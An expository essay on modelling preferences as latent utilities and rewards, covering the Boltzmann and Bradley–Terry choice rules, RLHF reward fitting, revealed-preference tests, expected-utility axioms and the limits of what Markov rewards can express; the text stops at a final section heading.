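# Preference as latent utility: what reward-maximising models of choice can and cannot capture

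## How choices are turned into a latent utility

Many models in economics, psychology and computer science treat a preference as a latent utility, a number that nobody observes directly. In these models, each option has a utility for the person choosing, and the person tends to take the option with the higher utility. An observer who sees enough choices can therefore infer the utilities. Economists use latent utilities to forecast demand, and AI companies use them to train chatbots.

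In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person types a question, a chatbot writes two answers, and the person clicks on the better one. A single click carries little information, but the company training the chatbot collects many thousands of them from many people. A program then looks for a score for every answer, such that the answers people picked mostly score higher than the ones they passed over. The program can also score answers that nobody has compared, and the company trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The people who click never give a number, so the scores are inferred using a formula that links scores to clicks, and this formula depends on assumptions about how people choose.

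### Rankings, utilities and rewards

A preference relation specifies, for any two options, which one is at least as good for the chooser. If tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee is not at least as good as tea, the chooser strictly prefers tea. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, require a consistent strict preference to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that someone who prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea. Negative transitivity means that someone who does not prefer tea to juice, and does not prefer juice to coffee, does not prefer tea to coffee. Together, the two properties rule out cycles.

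When there are finitely many options, such a ranking always has a utility function, which assigns numbers so that the preferred option of any pair has the higher one. For example, each option's number can be how many options it beats. Infinite sets and gambles need further conditions, which are given by representation theorems. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. In a cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, as they do with temperature. A thermometer's zero and unit are conventions, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's, that is true whichever zero and unit we choose.

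A ranking alone supports only ordinal utility. The chatbot's scores are cardinal, and the extra information comes from inconsistency in people's choices. If people choose one answer over another 95% of the time and over a third answer only 55% of the time, the first gap in utility is presumably larger.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains agents by trial and error, expresses the same idea in terms of reward. In Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.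 A delivery robot that loses 1 point for each of four steps and gains 10 on arrival has an undiscounted return of 6. When the options are whole courses of action, the return serves as their utility.

### From Samuelson to chatbots

The economists who first based a theory of demand on utility, in the 1870s, thought of it as a quantity of pleasure or pain, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up both the pleasure and the quantities and kept only the rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to start from behaviour. His condition was that someone who chooses A when B is available chooses B only when A is unavailable. A preference inferred from choices in this way is called a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which people report when asked. Hands describes each change as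 an attempt to tie the theory to something observable, but finds that economists never agreed on what its observable content was. Whether a preference is anything more than the choices is still disputed.

Samuelson's condition does not allow for error, so a person who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu violates it. Psychologists had dealt with this problem a decade earlier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting twice may give different answers. He concluded that the impression a sample makes must fluctuate around some typical value, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order, so the proportion of judgements favouring one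 sample measures the distance between them.

In Thurstone's simplest case, all samples fluctuate equally and independently. The distance between two samples is then the normal deviate for the proportion of times one is preferred to the other, multiplied by the square root of 2. If a judge prefers the first sample 73 times in 100, the deviate is 0.61 and the distance is about 0.87 standard deviations of one sample's fluctuations. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing on which the impressions follow a normal curve. He could still test it, since the spacing he obtained from one sample's fluctuations ought to agree with the spacing he obtained from another's.

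Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce used an axiom to derive the version for any number of options. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden turned Luce's version into a practical tool by tying utility to attributes that an analyst can measure, such as the cost and duration of a journey. In his random utility model, people choose the option with the highest utility after random noise is added.

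Rawat says that economists try to estimate what people want, while control engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it. In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning addresses the economists' problem by inferring the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour, a procedure that RLHF later applied to chatbots. Benavoli and Azzimonti regard its preference models as similar to those for ordinary objects, differing mainly in that people compare sequences of states and actions.

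### The Boltzmann choice rule

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the preference-based approach, identify one formula as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment. It takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics. For an option a from a set C of available options,

P(a | C) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(c)),

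where u is the latent utility, exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) to the power x, and the sum runs over every option c in C. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the chooser picks the higher utility. Here is what the rule predicts for three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0:

| β | Top option | Middle option | Bottom option | Top, against the middle option alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
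| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit, the top option wins every time.

With two options the rule simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model,

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(a) − u(b)))).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve, and its only input is the difference between the two utilities. Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive strength, and an option's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each option's strength to exp(β·u) gives the formula above.

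The exponential follows from utility maximisation with Gumbel noise. Suppose a chooser adds an independent random term to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest total. Each term follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Rodríguez's notes on the logit model give its density as exp(−x − e^(−x)). With β = 1, the derivation has four steps.

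1. The total for option a equals t with density e^(u(a)−t) · exp(−e^(u(a)−t)).
2. The total for any other option b stays below t with probability exp(−e^(u(b)−t)).
3. Option a wins at t if all its rivals stay below t. Multiplying the terms gives e^(u(a)−t) · exp(−S·e^(−t)), where S is the sum of e^(u(c)) over all the options.
4. Option a can win at any value of t, so integrate over t. Substituting z = e^(−t) leaves e^(u(a)) times the integral of exp(−S·z) from zero to infinity, which is e^(u(a)) / S.

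In the Boltzmann rule, β measures how small the noise is, because cutting the noise to a third has the same effect as tripling the utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention random utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann rule, but the two coincide when the noise is Gumbel, so only models with other kinds of noise are alternatives. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model, which statisticians call probit (the Gumbel version is logit). The choice of noise matters less when choices are nearly even than when they are lopsided. A 73% majority means a gap of 0.87 on Thurstone's scale and 0.99 on Bradley and Terry's at β = 1; a 95% majority means 2.33 and 2.94. The second gap is therefore 2.7 times the first on one scale and 3.0 times on the other. The units of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, but the ratio between gaps is supposed to be meaningful, and here it depends partly on the noise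 the analyst assumed.

Luce reached the same formula without mentioning noise. According to Rodríguez, he started by requiring that the odds of choosing a over b not depend on what else is on offer. If v(a) is the odds of choosing a over any fixed reference option, then the odds of a against b must be v(a)/v(b) on every menu. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to one, each option's probability is its share of the total v. Writing v as exp(β·u) gives the Boltzmann rule again. In the table, the top option is 2.7 times as likely as the middle one whether or not the bottom option is present.

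Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can lead to implausible predictions. Suppose a chatbot offers a poem and a summary, and a user picks each half the time. If the chatbot adds a second poem almost identical to the first, the rule predicts that the user will pick each text a third of the time, and so a poem two times in three, although the user probably still wants the summary half the time.

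### Fitting the numbers

To fit utilities, a program runs the formula backwards. Each recorded comparison has a winner w and a loser l, and the program computes a penalty for it, the logistic loss:

loss = −ln P(w over l) = ln(1 + exp(−β·(u(w) − u(l)))).

It then adjusts the utilities to minimise the total penalty. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, because the resulting utilities make the recorded choices most probable.

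Suppose β is 1 and two answers currently have scores of 1 and 0. The model gives the first a 0.73 probability of winning. The loss is 0.31 if a person picks the first answer and 1.31 if they pick the second. After each comparison, the program raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to how improbable the result was: by 0.27 of a step in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the increases and decreases in the gap balance when the gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 prefer it, no choices reduce the gap, so it grows until something outside the data stops it.

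A chatbot can give too many possible answers for a company to store a separate score for each, so the company uses the same loss to train a neural network that takes an answer as input and outputs a score. Training on a comparison of two answers therefore also changes the scores of similar answers. Some researchers instead start with a range of plausible reward functions and update the probability of each with Bayes' rule, but the calculation is often intractable for realistic problems.

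The program can only recover differences between scores, however many comparisons it receives. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as 7, 6 and 5, because the added 5 cancels in every subtraction. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 with β cut in half also predict the same choices. Thurstone faced this problem in 1927 and settled it by convention, using one specimen's value as the zero and the size of its fluctuations as the unit. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes good. A large gap could reflect either a strong preference or a mild one that the person follows very consistently.

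Clicks are also ambiguous when they come from many people. A 73% majority could come from individuals who all lean the same way but waver, or from 73 people who always prefer the first answer and 27 who always prefer the second. Bradley and Terry's formula gives 0.99 for both groups. Thurstone thought it safe to pool judges as long as the group "is not split in some curious way", with prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. Such a split is easy to imagine on disputed questions.

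### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

Clicks are only one kind of evidence about what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to stretch the Boltzmann rule over many others. Their recipe has two ingredients. The first is the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit. The second is what they call a grounding, a translation of each option into a trajectory, meaning a complete course of robot behaviour. The probability of the person's action is then the Boltzmann probability of the trajectory it stands for. (Jeon and colleagues attach the reward to the whole trajectory, so it plays the part of a return.)

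| What the person does | Options in the model | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | The one picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one shown |
| Pushes the robot's arm mid-task | Every push the person could have made | The robot's path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The robot stopping where it is, rather than carrying on |
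| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | The robot's actual path, or the one the person expected |

Corrections show most clearly how much the model depends on the grounding. A person pushes the robot's arm at one instant, but the reward applies to whole paths. The model therefore spreads the displacement along the path, keeping the endpoints fixed, and treats the resulting path as one the person chose over those that other pushes would have produced. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A comparison between a path over the rug and one around it shows that the robot should avoid the rug, but not whether reaching the goal matters, because both paths end there. A demonstration does show whether the goal matters, because the person could also have chosen paths that never reach it.

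If every kind of feedback is modelled as a Boltzmann choice, different kinds can be combined by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds, averaging over 50 known reward functions. Demonstrations were more informative at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were more informative later, for fine-tuning. The feedback came from simulated teachers that chose according to the assumed reward, not from people, so the result shows how to collect data only if the model is right.

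An implicit set of options is also a guess. Suppose someone demonstrates the long way round because they have never heard of the shortcut. A model that includes the shortcut among the options will infer that the person dislikes it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong set can lead to worse inferences. I also think the recipe's success in covering so many cases is weak evidence that people choose this way, because an analyst who may pick both the options and the grounding can describe nearly any behaviour as approximately rational.

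The paper's own justification for the exponential comes from a different direction. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, argued that people settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a condition on averages: the chooser's expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions satisfy that condition, and they select the one with maximum entropy, the most spread-out distribution that has the required average. Entropy is −Σ p(c)·ln p(c). Maximising it subject to the fixed average, with the probabilities adding up to one, gives

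−ln p(c) − 1 − λ + β·r(c) = 0,

where r(c) is the reward of option c, and λ and β are the multipliers for the two constraints. Solving for p(c) makes it proportional to exp(β·r(c)), which is the Boltzmann rule. Each shortfall corresponds to one β. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1, a shortfall of 0.05 gives β = 3, and a shortfall of 1 gives random choice.

This is a sensible policy for a modeller who knows only the average shortfall, but it is not evidence about how people err. For example, someone who never takes the middle option and takes the worst one 21% of the time also falls short by 0.42 on average, but the Boltzmann rule describes that person badly.

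### What the formula assumes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that work on aligning AI with "human rewards" treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. Psychologists have documented systematic departures from rational choice, and the Boltzmann rule can only treat them as noise. Its standard use makes six assumptions.

- The chooser has one stable ranking. Choices from different days, or from different people in a pooled dataset, count as noisy readings of the same utilities.
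- All options are comparable on one scale. Someone who cannot say whether a career in music would be better than one in medicine looks the same as someone who finds them equally good: both come out at 50–50. Benavoli and Azzimonti also present models with several conflicting utilities, which avoid this.
- The menu has no effect. Adding an option takes probability from the others in proportion and leaves their relative odds alone, as with the two poems.
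- Errors depend only on differences in utility. Two comparisons with the same gap have the same error rate, even if one pair consists of short jokes and the other of long legal memos. Thurstone's full equation allowed each specimen its own amount of fluctuation, and allowed a judge's impressions of two specimens to rise and fall together. He dropped both complications in his simplest case, which he recommended only for rather coarse scaling.
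- The chooser has correct beliefs about the options. If a user picks an answer without noticing that it contains an invented reference, the formula credits the answer, invention included, with higher utility. It has no separate term for what the user believed.
- The choice aims at the chooser's own reward. A paid rater may be applying the company's guidelines, and a guest may take the smaller slice of cake out of politeness. The rule attributes the result to their own tastes in both cases.

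## Theorems on which preferences a reward function can represent

Some preferences have no utility function that represents them, even if the chooser never makes a mistake. The Boltzmann rule assumes that one exists. In the mid-twentieth century, economists and mathematicians worked out when it does, and computer scientists have more recently asked the same question about reward functions.

### Bundles of goods

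Preferences over bundles of goods are harder to represent with a utility function than preferences over a finite list of options, because quantities can vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a preference over bundles has a continuous utility function if it is complete, transitive and continuous. Complete means that, given any two bundles, the chooser either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuous means that a strict preference between two bundles remains after sufficiently small changes to both.

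Continuity is easy to violate. For example, a buyer violates it by always preferring the bundle with more wine and considering the bread only when the wine is equal. Economists call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. The buyer prefers one glass with five loaves to one glass with one loaf, but adding even a drop of wine to the second bundle reverses the preference. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no real-valued function can represent such an ordering.

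The reason is a counting argument. For every quantity of wine, a utility function would have to leave a gap between the value of that wine with one loaf and its value with two. The gaps for different quantities could not overlap, because the bundle with more wine is always preferred. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible quantities of wine than there are fractions. If the shop sells wine only by the bottle and stocks finitely many bundles, a utility function with a large enough weight on wine gives the right ranking.

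An observer sees only some purchases, never the whole preference. Each purchase shows that the buyer considered the chosen bundle at least as good as anything else they could have afforded. Samuelson's condition compared purchases in pairs, and the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends it to chains. If purchases show that A is at least as good as B, either directly or through other bundles, then the buyer must never have bought B when A was strictly cheaper. Here is a violation with two goods:

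| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

At the first prices, the buyer could have bought (2, 1) with money left over, so (1, 2) must be better for them. The same reasoning at the second prices implies that (2, 1) is better.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, in which more of a good is always better, makes every purchase the best one affordable. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, also gives the theorem as a set of inequalities. Each purchase k needs a utility φₖ and a positive number λₖ, the value of an extra unit of money, such that for every other purchase s

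φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ · (cost of bundle s at prices k − cost of bundle k at prices k).

In the example the two right-hand sides are −λ₁ and −λ₂. Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

If the buyer had swapped the two purchases, taking more of whichever good was cheaper, they would have spent 4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Setting both φs to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's construction then gives the utility function U(x, y) = min(x + 2y − 4, 2x + y − 4). Its highest value within each budget is 0, at the bundle the buyer chose.

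Krishnamurthy points out that if any such utility function fits a finite set of purchases, then a continuous one with diminishing returns fits too. Purchases therefore cannot reveal a violation of Debreu's continuity condition. The lexicographic buyer would spend everything on wine at any prices, and so would someone with a very strong ordinary taste for wine.

Real buyers make small mistakes, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a buyer violates GARP. A purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 4 when the buyer spent 5. If e is above 0.8, both purchases still count as strict preferences and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the reduced budget of 4 exactly covers the other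 bundle, so the buyer could be indifferent between the bundles. The index is therefore 0.8, as if the buyer wasted up to a fifth of their money.

Experimenters have since measured this index in laboratories, but a high score means little if the budgets made violations impossible. For example, if prices stay the same and the buyer's income rises, a buyer who always spends the whole income cannot violate GARP.

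### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when someone choosing between gambles maximises expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They answered with four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an apple, a banana and chocolate.

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two gambles. Finding them equally good counts as a comparison, but having no view does not.
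- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if someone ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, then some chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good as the banana for certain.

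A preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when it has a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the preference does. This function is unique except for its unit and zero point.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to construct the utility function. The best outcome, here the apple, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, gets 0. If the chooser considers the banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.7. A coin toss between banana and chocolate is then worth 0.35, which is less than a 40% chance of the apple. This arithmetic relies on independence, which allows us to replace the banana in the coin toss with the equivalent 70% chance of the apple.

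Choices between gambles therefore give a cardinal scale even if people make no errors. The Boltzmann rule derives its scale from how often people contradict themselves, and the two scales may not agree. Someone might pick the banana over the chocolate nearly every time because the comparison is easy, even though the banana's utility, as measured by gambles, is barely above zero.

The theorem is not in doubt. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. The paper also proposes certifying that a learned reward model satisfies the axioms. Such a certificate would cover only the model, so the people who supplied the data might still violate the axioms.

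Economists have disputed independence more than any other axiom, partly because many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. (Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition, about adding options to a menu, although some papers use that name for both.) Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational choices do not show that people's goals violate the axioms. This defends the theorem but makes goals harder to infer from choices.

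Dropping continuity brings back the problem of the wine buyer, even with only three outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously. Shakerinava and colleagues consider a disaster so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Suppose there are also two safe outcomes, one better than the other. A 99.99% chance of the better outcome, with disaster otherwise, is worse than getting the lesser outcome for certain, while a 100% chance is better. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as the lesser outcome, so continuity fails.

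In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still maximise expected utility, but that each utility may be a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. In the disaster case two numbers are enough. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and considers ordinary utility only when those probabilities are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to rewards collected step by step. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its risk, and pursues reward only where both directions are equally risky. This is stricter than most people's idea of caution. Two real actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that followed the rule would give up almost any reward for a tiny reduction in risk and would rarely use the second number.

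### Rewards for single steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to each outcome as a whole, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards over time. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these rewards, where each reward is a single number.

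Bowling and colleagues investigate when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference over gambles whose outcomes are histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length beyond some point.

If this preference satisfies the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward follows immediately. At each step t, pay the agent the change in utility:

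r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, because the utilities in between cancel. For example, suppose a guest wants exactly one cup of coffee, and the utilities of no cups, one cup and two cups are 0, 5 and 2. The first cup earns a reward of 5 and the second a reward of −3, for a total of 2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split any reward for a whole trajectory into rewards for single steps. This works because the paper assumes that the state at each step identifies everything that came before.

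The axioms therefore guarantee a history-dependent reward, but using one can take a lot of memory and computation. The agent may need to remember everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. The standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. If that step contains no record of earlier cups, a Markov reward must assign the same value to the second cup as to the first, so it cannot represent the guest's preference.

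To exclude such preferences, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for every step t. For any two futures A and B, the chooser must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- step t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B without the step;
- step t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A without the step.

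Setting their expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Under the axiom, putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. If γ(t) = 1, the chooser does not care which of the two futures the step delays. The guest violates the axiom because a first cup of coffee is better than nothing by 5, but after that cup, a second is worse than nothing by 3.

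When B is the empty history, which has a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(t then A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A), so the Markov reward for a step is the utility of that step alone. The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a Markov reward and a discount γ(t) whose expected discounted sum ranks every gamble over histories correctly. The reward is unique except for its unit. Its zero point is fixed, because adding a positive constant to every step's reward would favour longer histories. The preference also determines the discount, so an engineer who picks one for convenience is changing the goal.

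Two earlier papers reached similar formulas from other axioms. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) studied rankings of state and policy combinations, arguing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational and deriving one that may vary with the state and the action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh studied rankings of gambles over finite trajectories and added a single axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how the chooser compares futures. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. The multiplier can exceed 1, which makes the future matter more after that step. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1 and leaves a plain sum of rewards. Under a still stronger axiom, only the starting and final states count, which is plausible for chess but not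 for gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

None of these results gives an agent a reason to act at random, because independence implies that tossing a coin between two plans is never better than choosing the better one. A Boltzmann policy, however, randomises at every choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying the axioms only to chance events in the world and not to the agent's own randomness. A bonus for unpredictable behaviour can then follow from the axioms. This justifies the Boltzmann rule as a deliberate strategy, but not as a description of people's errors, which is how RLHF uses it.

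### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learning agent, Bob, and wants a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. They prove that for some combinations of environment and goal, no such reward exists. The same is true if Alice instead ranks policies or trajectories.

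Their main example can be restated with a guard who patrols two buildings equally often. The guard can walk clockwise or anticlockwise in each building, and the manager wants the guard to walk in opposite directions in the two buildings. Let a and b be the rewards for walking clockwise and anticlockwise in the first building, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the second.

| First building | Second building | Total reward | Acceptable? |
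|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Anticlockwise | a + d | Yes |
| Anticlockwise | Clockwise | b + c | Yes |
| Clockwise | Clockwise | a + c | No |
| Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | b + d | No |

The acceptable policies must earn more than the others, so a + d > a + c and b + c > b + d. Adding the two inequalities gives a + b + c + d > a + b + c + d, which is a contradiction.

The manager's preferences violate what Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, because the first direction reverses the preference over the second. In another example from Abel and colleagues, Alice cares about what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. No reward function can represent this preference either, but for a less interesting reason, because the policies she distinguishes produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

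*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make a set of policies the optimal ones if and only if the set consists of every policy that uses only permitted actions, given a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. A Markov reward cannot express a goal such as "always go in the same direction", because that goal links the choice in one state to the choice in another. It also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

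Whether a reward function can express a goal also depends on what counts as expressing it. Suppose the manager accepts anything except walking anticlockwise in both buildings. No reward function makes the three acceptable policies equal and the fourth worse, because the three are equal only if both directions earn the same reward in each building, which makes the fourth equal too. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, the manager can give a reward of 1 for clockwise and 0 for anticlockwise.

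Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible goals therefore also arise outside specially constructed cases. People's goals are not random sets of policies, however, so the experiment does not show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

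A designer can often avoid the problem by describing the states differently. If the guard's state in the second building includes the direction taken in the first, the manager can give a reward of 1 for taking the opposite direction. If every state includes the entire history, every history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends on both the goal and how the designer defines the states.

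### Every fixed policy maximises some reward

A single policy is much easier to express with a reward function than a set of policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for a reward of +1 for following the policy and −1 for doing anything else. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that spins in a corner all day maximises a reward for spinning in that corner. If any reward is allowed, every such agent maximises some reward, so knowing this doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

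Economists face the same problem. If someone is indifferent between all bundles, every purchase they make is optimal, so Krishnamurthy rules this out by requiring that more of a good is always better. The same utility function must also explain purchases at several different prices. With these restrictions, a buyer can fail the test for utility maximisation.

Claims about rewards need similar restrictions. If the vacuum cleaner's reward can depend only on the dust left on the floor, and must always be higher when less dust is left, then spinning in the corner is no longer optimal. Another option is to require the same reward to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues show that some goals have a suitable reward in each environment separately but no single reward that works in all of them.

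Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals by behaviour. If the goal is simply a policy, an agent needs only enough intelligence to carry out that policy. They therefore define goals over histories, without reference to any environment, and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them.

The +1 and −1 construction and the guard example are consistent, because the construction makes one given policy optimal, whereas the guard's manager wants two policies to rank above two others. The claim that a reward represents a person's preferences is like the manager's requirement, because it also covers options the person did not choose.

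### Incomparable goals and richer rewards

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects to the completeness axiom. A designer who writes down a Markov reward implicitly accepts all five axioms, and completeness requires ranking happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. Some philosophers think such things are incomparable. If they are right, a single number imposes a ranking that the designer does not have. The paper asks researchers to recognise what rewards exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, without abandoning rewards.

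A response, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), accepts the Markov Reward Theorem on its own terms. It argues that evolution is goal-directed in a more open-ended sense, in which organisms regulate their temperature and acidity to persist.

One alternative is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. For the guard, one reward could count clockwise rounds and another could count anticlockwise rounds, and the manager could require at least one of each per night.

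The extra expressive power allows preferences that violate independence. Suppose the requirement applies to averages, and the guard tosses a coin before each shift to decide whether to walk clockwise in both buildings or anticlockwise in both. On average the guard completes one round in each direction and meets the requirement, although either plan alone fails it. Independence rules this out, because a gamble between two unacceptable plans should also be unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues find similar violations in constrained decision problems, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

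Preferences defined by several rewards can still be complete. A lexicographic comparison, for example, ranks every pair of policies. Goals are incomparable only if the designer leaves two policies unranked whenever one is better on some rewards and worse on others. The agent then needs another rule for choosing between them.

A reward machine addresses the problem of memory with a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far and changes the rewards accordingly. The guard's machine would need to store only the direction taken in the first building. A table of goal languages in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists reward machines and lexicographic rewards as more expressive than Markov rewards. Abel and Ho treat a reward as notation whose meaning is the preference it induces. Notations also differ in how easy they are to compute with, and ease of computation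 is the main attraction of Markov rewards.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a different kind of memory, a quantity called a stock, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Memory cannot repair every violation, however. Bowling and colleagues describe a risk-averse agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Suppose it values a policy at the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a value of 1. If the state records the first number, a Markov reward can make this better policy optimal. But the agent's ranking of gambles still violates independence. Variance is not an average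 of separate values for each outcome, so no amount of memory can turn the ranking into an expected sum of rewards.

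## Theorems on what choices reveal about a reward function

Even if a reward function describes a person's preferences, an observer may be unable to recover it from their choices, because several reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. Identifiability depends on the preference model, which is the rule the observer assumes people use to turn rewards into choices. If people use a different rule, the preference model is misspecified, and even unlimited data may lead the observer to the wrong reward function.

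### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

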